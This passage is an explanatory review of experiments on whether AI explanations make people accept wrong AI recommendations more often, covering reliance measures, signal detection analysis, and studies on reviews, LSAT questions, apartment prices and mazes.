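# Do AI explanations increase overreliance? The replication record

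## What the finding claims and how it is measured

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. The software assesses, for example, a skin lesion, a loan application or a hotel review, and offers a recommendation. Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. A common proposal for encouraging it is to add an explanation, which gives the grounds for the recommendation in a form such as highlighted words, similar past cases or written reasons. The hope was that people would reject a recommendation if they could see that its grounds were bad.

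Experiments around 2020 and 2021 reported that people who saw explanations accepted the AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Later results are mixed, but part of the disagreement is only apparent, because researchers have used the same name for different claims and counted acceptance in different ways.

### A typical experiment

Participants see a case and an AI recommendation, then decide. Researchers randomly assign them to see the same recommendations either with explanations or without them (the prediction-only condition). Some studies add a group that works without any AI. Researchers include some wrong recommendations because they can't measure overreliance on an AI that makes no mistakes. They either pick cases that a real model misjudged or simulate the AI by writing its output themselves.

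In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people from the recruitment platform Prolific to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a real text classifier with 86% accuracy. Half the participants saw only its prediction, while the other half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it. Each person judged two practice reviews with feedback and then 16 without. They earned a flat fee plus 12 cents per correct answer on those 16.

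A classifier that good would get only about two of 16 random reviews wrong, too few for the researchers to learn much about how people treat wrong advice. So they chose eight reviews it had classified correctly and eight it had misclassified, which made its accuracy in the study no better than chance. Participants received a general description of the AI but no accuracy figure.

The participants were also typical of such studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. The average sample was about 309 people.

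### Three claims that often run together

"Explanations don't solve overreliance" can mean that people accept wrong AI advice about as often with explanations as when they see only the AI's prediction. It can also mean that they accept wrong advice more often with explanations. Some writers mean that people end up worse off than they would have been with no AI at all.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give all three versions of the claim in the background to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They write that explanations have failed to reduce overreliance, that explanations appear to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions, and that people do worse on the cases an AI gets wrong than if they had worked without it. Stanford HAI's plain-language account of their work, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*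 (2023), includes only the mildest version, that explanations do not reduce overreliance.

These claims need different evidence. A failure to reduce overreliance is a null result, which a small study can produce even when explanations help somewhat, so it matters how large a benefit the data cannot rule out. To show an increase, a study must find more overreliance in the explanation group than in the prediction-only group. The comparison with no AI needs a different baseline, either people who worked alone or the same people's unaided answers.

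The no-AI claim may also be true for reasons unrelated to explanations. If a bare recommendation already misleads people on the cases where the AI is wrong, the group with explanations will do worse than the no-AI group on those cases even if the explanations changed nothing. Almost any influence from an AI makes people less accurate on the cases it gets wrong, so whether they do worse overall depends on how they do on the other cases.

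Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that AI explanations increase overreliance and also increase acceptance of correct advice. A single overreliance figure is therefore inadequate because it leaves out the second effect.

### Acceptance, discrimination and accuracy

Let *a* be the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and *o* the share of wrong ones. Overreliance is *o*, and underreliance is 1 − *a*. Discrimination is how well people's acceptance separates correct recommendations from wrong ones, rather than how often they accept overall. Its simplest measure is *a* − *o*, which is zero both for someone who accepts everything and for someone who accepts nothing.

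Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology for how people tell a signal from noise, offers a more careful pair of measures:

d′ = z(*a*) − z(*o*)

c = −½[z(*a*) + z(*o*)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Likewise, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

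The formulas assume that each recommendation leaves some impression of how sound it looks. Correct recommendations look sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, and the person accepts any recommendation that looks sounder than a certain cut-off. The measure d′ is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two apart, a point *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) makes about detectors in general. The measure c is the location of the cut-off. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply both measures to AI advice in *Beyond AI advice*, and read a negative c as a leaning towards acceptance and a positive c as a leaning towards rejection.

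Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, the formulas fail for a participant who accepts all the wrong recommendations or none. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction, which adds half a case to the count and one case to the total. Someone who accepts all eight wrong recommendations then scores 8.5/9, or 0.94. With four out of four the score would be 0.90, so individual values of d′ depend a little on the length of the test.

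Now take a task with two options. Without explanations, people accept 80% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. With explanations they accept 90% and 67%. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are correct, the accuracy of person and AI together is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*): the correct advice that people accept plus the wrong advice that they reject. (This holds only for two options. With more, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose another wrong answer, so rejection does not guarantee error recovery, which means getting to the right one.)

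| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, acceptance of correct advice | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| *o*, acceptance of wrong advice | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| *a* − *o* | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 74% | 79% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 62% |

Overreliance is 17 points higher with explanations, which is a large increase. Participants are no worse at telling good advice from bad (d′ is the same), but they accept more of both, so the whole change is in the response criterion, c.

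The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. People gain almost five percentage points when it is right 80% of the time, because there is far more good advice than bad to accept, but lose three or four when it is right half the time. With these numbers, they break even when the AI is right about 63% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore look beneficial in one experiment and harmful in another, depending on how many AI errors the researchers include. Experiments that use equal amounts of correct and wrong advice, like the one by Schemmer and colleagues, will tend to show extra acceptance as harmful. Even the better figure in the table, 79%, is below the 80% that the AI would score alone, so it is not complementary performance, in which person and AI together do better than either alone.

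Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general version. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who cannot tell its good advice from its bad and follows 70% of its recommendations has an expected accuracy of 58%. Following all of them raises this to 70%, even though the person's judgement has not improved. They also describe two hypothetical explanation designs for the same AI that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the other, they follow 90%, including every wrong recommendation. The two designs would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

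The difference *a* − *o* also has a weakness. In the table it falls while d′ stays the same, so a researcher who reported only the difference would conclude that explanations had damaged discrimination. The two measures diverge because percentages have a ceiling, which leaves *a* less room to rise from 0.80 than *o* has from 0.50. d′ accounts for this if the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, but that is hard to check in a 16-case experiment.

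*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result close to the worked example. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of AI advice and by 3.8 with another. But participants corrected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding from the gain that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, and on these figures the warning is correct.

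The meaning of c also depends on what a study treats as the signal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people worked on word puzzles, either without AI or with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Compared with the no-AI group, c was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation plus explanation and uncertainty cues, while neither d′ nor accuracy differed significantly. A "hit" in this study is finding a theme that is present in the puzzle, whereas in the table it is accepting correct advice. So although the pattern resembles the one in the table, the lower c means that participants needed less evidence before declaring a theme, which does not by itself mean that they deferred more to the AI.

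### What the person would have answered alone

Both *a* and *o* count agreement, and people can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. If someone would have mistaken a fake review for a genuine one without help, and the AI makes the same mistake, their agreement is counted as overreliance even though the AI didn't change their answer.

People often make the same mistake as the AI independently. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, in which AI advice came without explanations and was wrong 23% of the time. In 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong and the person's own judgement differed from it. In about 10%, or roughly four in ten of the AI's errors, the person had already made the same mistake. When people disagreed with a wrong AI, they gave up their own correct answer only 20% of the time. But if nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with, as Berger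 and colleagues assume in their model, people accepted about 55% of all the wrong advice. Underreliance was the bigger problem when people and the AI disagreed, because people adopted correct advice that contradicted them just 34% of the time.

Schemmer and colleagues address this by having participants give a first answer before they see the advice and a final answer afterward. The researchers compute two ratios, using only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people change after correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that they keep after wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the same scheme, explains that the other cases are dropped because an observer cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree.

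| First answer | AI advice | If the person ends up with the AI's answer, acceptance rates count it as | First-answer measures count it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | appropriate reliance | nothing (excluded) |
| Wrong | Right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance (raises RAIR) |
| Right | Wrong | overreliance | overreliance (lowers RSR) |
| Wrong | Wrong | overreliance | nothing (excluded) |

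In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase (p = 0.05). RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a real benefit, arguing that RSR would also have dropped if people had simply accepted more advice. They also read the 71.9% in the prediction-only condition as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong.

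The two ratios together contradict that second reading. Without explanations, an RSR of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time. They were about equally reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. In signal-detection terms, d′ on these group averages rises from about 0.04 without explanations to about 0.23 with them, which means people went from essentially no ability to distinguish correct advice from wrong advice to very little. The improvement may be real, but final accuracy was only 56.3% with explanations and 53.9% without, and neither group achieved complementary performance.

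According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), researchers can also use a person's own first answer to calculate the best performance available from combining that answer with the AI's recommendation, and use this as the benchmark instead of perfection.

Collecting these first answers is open to good objections, though. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's advice arrives, and that people may anchor on their first answer. Answering first is also a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice, and researchers use such steps to lower overreliance. Asking for a first answer may therefore reduce the overreliance a study is trying to measure. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a design with two or more steps, so their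 levels of overreliance are not directly comparable with those from older experiments that showed the case and the advice together. Comparing the effect of explanations within one experiment is safer, but it assumes that explanations work the same way on people who have already committed to an answer.

Berger and colleagues also applied the signal-detection measures to 16 explanation conditions from four of their datasets, which added about 50,000 decisions. They found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c. If explanations generally made people more willing to accept advice, c should have fallen in most of these conditions.

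### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication repeats a study with the same task, materials and measures on new participants to check whether the original result was a fluke. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different task, explanation or population to see how far the result generalizes.

A failed direct replication with enough participants casts serious doubt on the original finding, but when a conceptual replication fails, the original finding may still hold for the task it tested. Direct replications are scarce in this field, so most of its apparent contradictions don't settle whether the original finding was wrong.

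The first experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues tested 340 people with a simulated AI that proposed exits from mazes. On easy mazes, overreliance was the same with and without explanations, which they describe as replicating prior results. The replication is conceptual, since the earlier results came from other tasks, such as reading comprehension. It reproduces the failure of explanations to reduce overreliance, but doesn't support the stronger claim that explanations increase it. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance. This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, because they never used mazes.

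## The case that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

Common methods for explaining an AI's recommendation show support for whatever answer the AI reached. If the AI misclassifies a negative review as positive, the software highlights the most positive words in the review. People therefore get a reason to agree whether the AI is right or wrong, and on this view they lower their standard for accepting its advice. Explanations would then increase both overreliance and acceptance of good advice.

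The main evidence comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They designed their experiment to address a weakness in earlier studies, which had mostly seemed to favour explanations.

### Why earlier gains in accuracy proved little

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a real classifier with 87% accuracy. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. People who worked alone got 51.1% right, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 61.9% for those who saw only the AI's prediction, 69.7% for those who saw the prediction and two similar reviews from the training data, and 72.5% for those who saw the prediction and a heatmap that shaded the most influential words.

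The gain of almost 11 points with heatmaps could come entirely from people agreeing with the AI more often. When an AI is right 87% of the time and people are guessing, almost anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy. Even if they couldn't tell its good labels from its bad ones at all, by the accuracy formula given earlier they would score 61.9% by accepting 66% of its labels and 72.5% by accepting 80%.

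The real figures are close to that. People with heatmaps accepted 78.7% of the labels, which, given their accuracy, implies that they accepted about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between these two rates in this condition. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reread these results in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) and concluded that every feature Lai and Tan added had made people accept more of the AI's labels, right or wrong.

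Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in earlier experiments, on tasks that included loan defaults, house prices and low blood oxygen during surgery. In every experiment they listed, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. Such experiments can't show whether explanations help people judge advice, and they tend to hide any harm.

### The experiment by Bansal and colleagues

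Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People would then gain little by always agreeing with the AI, and each could correct some of the other's mistakes. The study used three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying Amazon book reviews the same way, and answering multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Each task used a real AI, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained for that task.

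Mechanical Turk workers did one of the tasks under one of these conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's recommendation with a confidence score
- the same, plus an explanation of the recommended answer
- the same, plus explanations of the AI's top two answers
- an adaptive display, which explained the recommended answer when the AI was confident and the top two when it was not
- for the reviews only, the adaptive display with highlights chosen by a human expert instead of by software

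Each condition had about 100 participants. They learned after each case whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. On the reviews, they could earn a further bonus by scoring above 90%. Always agreeing with the AI would not have earned it, because the AI was right 84% of the time.

The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases. The researchers found no software that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of them wrote short arguments, which a 2026 experiment later reused. The arguments for correct answers came from a test-preparation book, and the researcher made up an argument for every wrong option in the same tone and at the same length. This makes the LSAT task a hard test of whether explanations help people catch errors. A real system's bad explanations might be easier to spot.

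Every group that saw a recommendation also saw a confidence score, so the experiment has no strictly prediction-only condition. Bansal and colleagues chose this tougher baseline because most models can produce a confidence score and explanations ought to add something to it. But this means the comparison group already had a cue for when to doubt the AI, and explanations might affect overreliance differently in people without one.

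| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, and how many the AI got wrong | 50, 8 wrong | 50, 8 wrong | 20, 7 wrong |
| Accuracy of the AI | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Accuracy of unaided people in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Overall accuracy, explaining the recommended answer against confidence only | 88% against 89% (p = 0.24) | no significant difference (p = 0.22) | no significant difference (p = 0.64) |
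| Effect of that explanation on accuracy when the AI was wrong (not tested for significance) | lower | 5% higher | lower |

Every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, for example, people alone scored 82% in the main experiment, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its recommendations and confidence scores reached 89%. But no kind of explanation produced significantly higher accuracy than the confidence score alone. Explaining two answers instead of one made no significant difference, and neither did replacing the software's highlights with an expert's. The adaptive display reduced agreement when the AI was unsure, as the researchers intended, but this didn't lead to significantly better decisions.

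The well-known conclusion that explanations increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice comes from splitting the results by whether the AI was right. Bansal and colleagues chart accuracy for each case, without significance tests. Acceptance can be worked out from accuracy for the reviews, which had only two options, but not for the LSAT questions, where someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one.

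In the chart, explaining the recommended answer generally went with higher accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell on beer reviews and the LSAT but rose on book reviews. The researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less on book reviews because most people could see its mistakes there for themselves. This fits their survey, in which 30% of participants on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT. However, the confidence-only group saw the same mistakes and got the same feedback, so this doesn't explain why the group with explanations did better.

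The pattern on beer reviews has some independent support. In a pilot with 50 people per condition and a simpler classifier, explaining the recommended answer also raised accuracy slightly when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

The evidence on overreliance also rests on very few AI errors. Everyone on a given task saw the same cases, and the AI was wrong on only eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. A hundred participants per condition is enough to estimate fairly precisely how explanations affected acceptance of the wrong advice on those eight beer reviews, but the result might have been different with another eight.

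### Two experiments with other measures

Zhang and colleagues also tried to narrow the accuracy gap between people and AI. Their Mechanical Turk participants used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a real model. People were right 63% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Participants answered first, then saw the model's prediction and chose which answer to keep. One group also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, contributed to the model's prediction.

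The study measured how often people switched to the model's answer when it differed from theirs. Those who saw the chart did not switch significantly more or less often than those who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.66). This is very weak evidence for or against the view that explanations raise acceptance, because each group had only nine people. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. The comparison was also not randomized, because the researchers recruited the explanation group separately, after the other groups had finished.

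Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran much larger experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four preregistered studies, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated New York apartment prices with help from a real statistical model. Some saw only the model's price. Others also saw its formula, including how much it added for each bathroom and square foot, which this report counts as an explanation.

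The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented to test whether people would catch the mistake. In the initial study of 1,250 people, those who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than those who didn't (p = 0.003). The result held among 750 new participants when the researchers scaled prices down to typical US levels (p < 0.001). The second study is nearly a direct replication, although the same team ran it.

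The finding also held in a later study of 800 people. But in another study, where 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they heard about the model, seeing the formula made no significant difference (p = 0.85).

These results are the best statistical evidence that an explanation can increase overreliance, but they don't quite fit the claim that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. On ordinary apartments, where people would have done better to follow the model, the researchers found no significant difference between how closely people followed a simple model with a visible formula and a more complex one with a hidden formula. If seeing the formula had made people more trusting in general, they should have followed the model more closely here too. People who follow bad advice more and good advice about the same have become worse at telling the two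 apart, whereas Bansal and colleagues describe a general shift towards acceptance. The studies also tested a single model on a single task, with only a few unusual apartments.

### Why an explanation might persuade

One proposed mechanism is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, an explanation should raise acceptance even when it contains no useful information. Lai and Tan tested this by shading random words in the hotel reviews. People accepted 73.4% of the AI's labels with random shading, significantly more than with no shading. They accepted significantly more again, 78.7%, with the real heatmap, so its content also mattered. Even telling people that the AI was only 50% accurate made them accept more of its labels than telling them nothing about its accuracy.

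*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared real explanations with empty ones. The idea came from a social psychology experiment at a library photocopier, where people let someone with a small job go ahead of them 60% of the time when that person gave no reason, and 93% of the time when the person gave the empty reason that they needed to make copies. Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people in Germany, all with an IT background, a mock-up of a diet app with simulated recommendations. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". On most questions about trust, both explanation groups gave higher median ratings than the group without explanations, and the ratings were about as high with empty explanations as with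 real ones. The researchers ran no significance tests because the groups were so small.

People can say they trust a system without following its advice, so trust ratings don't measure acceptance. The study included one behavioural measure. Participants were choosing meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten people given empty explanations and four of the ten given real ones. If explanations had no effect, a gap as large as zero against four would still occur about 9% of the time. Choosing the salad also wasn't overreliance, because it wasn't a wrong answer. And even the empty explanation had some content, since it contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result.

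Other experiments count against the idea that any explanation raises acceptance. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or didn't. People who saw the explanations that didn't make sense underestimated the system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. People who saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked were less likely to follow it than people who saw no explanation. So explanations can also make an AI look incompetent, and the competence account is more believable if people judge competence by how sensible the explanation looks. People could still overrely on the AI, because it can give a sensible-looking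 reason for a wrong answer.

Another mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An explanation may strengthen this tendency by directing attention to the evidence for that answer. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a book review that begins with praise and ends with criticism, which the AI misread as positive. If only the positive sentence is highlighted, a reader could stop there and miss the criticism. In their pilot, people followed wrong advice less when the display also highlighted evidence for the other answer. But they did no better when the AI was right, so the added highlights may have weakened the AI's influence without improving people's judgement.

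The apartment studies help separate anchoring from a simpler problem with attention. In two of the studies, participants guessed the model's price before they saw it. People who saw a simple formula with two features guessed well, which could have anchored them on a price that was too high. Those who saw a formula with eight features guessed worse than any other group, so anchoring explains their results less well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still did worse. When they next added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the formula no longer made a significant difference. That suggests the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, although anchoring on the model's own price could still have played a part.

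People may also follow the AI to save the effort of checking each recommendation. They may rely on a general impression of the AI, which explanations could improve even if no one reads them closely. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Of those who had seen explanations, 138 mentioned using them, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 used them to skim the text faster. One participant reported going with the AI every time after several mistakes. These are self-reports, so many participants may have checked the AI's reasoning without mentioning it. Participants were paid bonuses for accuracy, so if they were saving effort, they did so despite that incentive.

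None of these experiments isolates a single mechanism. A highlighted phrase can make an AI look competent, draw attention to one answer and save reading time at the same time.

### From "did not help" to "increased overreliance"

Explanations can leave accuracy unchanged either because they had no effect or because they led people to accept more good advice and more bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out. So a finding that explanations did not improve accuracy is not evidence that they increased overreliance.

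Accuracy on the beer reviews reveals little about overreliance. Suppose people without explanations accept 95% of the AI's correct recommendations and 42% of its wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they produce the 89% accuracy that Bansal and colleagues observed. If explanations lower people's standard for acceptance just enough to raise the first figure to 96%, the second rises to about 46%. Accuracy changes by about 0.2 percentage points, because the AI is right on 42 of the 50 reviews. The flat accuracy is therefore equally compatible with a modest increase in overreliance and with no increase.

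The beer review results that Bansal and colleagues report do rule out one literal reading of the claim, that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by the same number of percentage points. If both had risen by five points, accuracy should have risen by more than three points, but the reported averages and spread allow a gain of less than one. The claim has to be that explanations make people readier to accept advice in general. On this task, that would show up mostly on the AI's mistakes, because people already accept nearly all of its good advice.

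Some null results show no sign of greater reliance. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people with AI help were slightly more confident in their answers than people without it, but there was no evidence that explanations had any further effect. A study like this supports the claim that explanations did not help, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that they increase overreliance.

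The stronger claim appears where the evidence supports only the weaker one, starting with the original paper. Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Their evidence is a pattern on two of three tasks, with no significance test, so anyone who cites the abstract accurately will still overstate the evidence.

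*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the 2021 experiment, goes further. They write that the mere presence of explanations can increase people's trust in an AI's recommendations, and cite Zhang and colleagues among five sources. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, confidence scores raised reliance, while explanations had no measurable effect. The citation would make more sense as a reference to their discussion of Lai and Tan's results. Elsewhere, Fok and Weld correctly list the study among those in which explanations failed to improve decisions, and their main argument is that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues, as described earlier, also give the weaker and stronger claims side by side in their background section. Three papers can't show how common the habit is, but all three come from researchers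 who ran major experiments on the question.

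## The case that explanations help when they make checking cheaper

If people follow an AI partly to save effort, an explanation might reduce overreliance by making the AI's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues based their 2023 experiments on this idea. They argue that biases such as anchoring don't make overreliance inevitable, because people overrule software when enough is at stake. For instance, few people accept a suggested auto-reply when writing an important email to their boss.

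Their account comes from behavioural economics. People weigh the effort a strategy takes against its benefits, often without being aware of it. Someone who receives a recommendation can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or simply rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it cuts the time and effort of checking the recommendation by enough to make checking worthwhile.

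### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose a correct answer pays 20 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who always accepts its answer earns 16 cents per case on average. Someone who checks perfectly and corrects every mistake earns 20 cents, so the check is worth 4 cents. In general, a perfect check is worth (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the share of recommendations that are correct and *B* is the pay for a correct answer. A person who cares only about money and effort will check when this extra pay is worth more to them than the effort of checking.

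| Situation | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 cents | 6 cents | rely |
| Explanation that is easy to check | 4 cents | 2 cents | check |
| Explanation that is laborious to check | 4 cents | 5 cents | rely |
| No explanation, double pay | 8 cents | 6 cents | check |
| Easy explanation, but the person thinks the AI is right 95% of the time | 1 cent | 2 cents | rely |

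The laborious explanation makes checking easier, but not by enough to change what people do. An experiment that tested it would find no effect on overreliance, even though a somewhat better explanation of the same kind might have a large effect.

The last row shows how this account could be combined with the view that explanations persuade. The decision to check depends on how accurate the person believes the AI to be. An explanation that makes the AI look competent makes checking seem less valuable, and if this outweighs the reduction in effort, people will check less than before. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of their experiments, for example by telling participants nothing about the AI's accuracy, so they tested only the effect of reducing the effort.

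The example also assumes that a check supplies the right answer. When there are several options, a check may show only that the AI is wrong. If solving a case from scratch still costs 6 cents, a 2-cent check then costs 3.2 cents on average, because the AI is wrong in one case in five and those cases must also be solved from scratch. That is still below 4 cents, but a 3-cent check would average 4.2 cents and would no longer be worth making.

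Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI, rather than less effort to check it.

### The five maze studies

The researchers used mazes so they could control the task's difficulty. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The main explanation was a line showing the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

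The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited on Prolific. They practised with feedback, then worked through the test mazes without it. In the first three studies they received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes.

In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means more overreliance in the first group named. The ratios are converted from the researchers' estimates, and the ranges are 95% credible intervals.

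| Study | What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze difficulty, and prediction only or drawn route | 340 | Prediction only against drawn route: 1.2 on easy mazes (0.2 to 8.8), 2.5 on medium (0.7 to 8.0), 5.7 on hard (2.4 to 15.8) |
| 2 | Route written as directions or drawn | 340, including 170 from Study 1 | Written against drawn: 5.1 on medium mazes (1.7 to 16.1), 5.1 on hard (2.0 to 13.1) |
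| 3 | How obvious the route made an error, on hard mazes | 286, including 255 from Studies 1 and 2 | Prediction only against a route that stopped at the wall: 28 (3.7 to 213). No overreliance with a route that changed colour at the wall |
| 4 | Pay per correct answer, and prediction only or drawn route, on hard mazes | 114 | 1 cent against 50 cents: 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3). Prediction only against drawn route: 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |
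| 5 | Price that people put on explanations | 76 | Drawn routes worth 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (5 to 29), and 19 more than written directions (10 to 28) |

The five studies' samples add up to 1,156, but the paper gives a total of 731 because many participants count in more than one study. Study 2 compared 170 new people, who all saw written directions, with the 170 from Study 1 who had seen drawn routes. Study 3 added 31 new people to 255 who had done hard mazes in the first two studies. Counting each person once gives 340 + 170 + 31 + 114 + 76 = 731.

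Because the first three studies share participants, they are not independent confirmations. If the people who saw drawn routes in Study 1 were unusually careful by chance, drawn routes would have looked better in Study 2 as well. The new groups in Studies 2 and 3 also joined later, so participants were not randomly assigned to the kind of explanation they saw.

#### Task difficulty

On hard mazes, the drawn route greatly reduced overreliance. Results in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, imply that overreliance for a typical participant and maze was about 67% with the prediction only and 27% with the route. Accuracy on hard mazes also rose, in an unplanned analysis. Since four in five recommendations were right, accuracy could hardly have risen if people had also begun to reject many correct exits. The route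 therefore seems to have helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious of the AI.

Study 1 in the same workshop paper reproduced the earlier null results on easy mazes, but the paper implies that a typical participant accepted a wrong exit on these mazes only about 0.3% of the time without any explanation. There was almost no overreliance for an explanation to reduce. The easy mazes therefore did not recreate what made the earlier results worrying, which was that people often accepted wrong advice and explanations did not stop them.

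The easy-maze estimate is also too imprecise to show that the effects were equal. Its interval, from 0.2 to 8.8, includes the effect on hard mazes. The researchers tested each difficulty level separately, and finding a clear effect at one level but an unclear effect at another does not establish that the two effects differ. Study 1 is good evidence that the route helped on hard mazes, but weaker evidence that difficulty was the reason.

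#### How hard the explanation is to use

The written directions in Study 2 gave the same route as the drawing, but as a list of steps such as "left, up, right", so people had to trace the steps through the maze themselves to check them. Overreliance was clearly higher with the written directions than with the drawn route. It did not differ from overreliance with the prediction alone at any level of difficulty, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

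This result fits the cost-benefit account well. It is also some evidence against the idea that people accept AI answers more readily just because an explanation is present, since the written directions should then have raised overreliance.

Study 3 tested how low overreliance could go. For 16 people, the line stopped where it met a wall. For another 15, it turned blue from that point on, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. The researchers conclude that people don't follow an AI when they know it is wrong. That is plausible, although each person saw only about three wrong exits. A line that changes colour whenever the AI has made a mistake is also more of a warning than an explanation, and software that could reliably detect its own errors would do better not to recommend those answers.

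#### Payment
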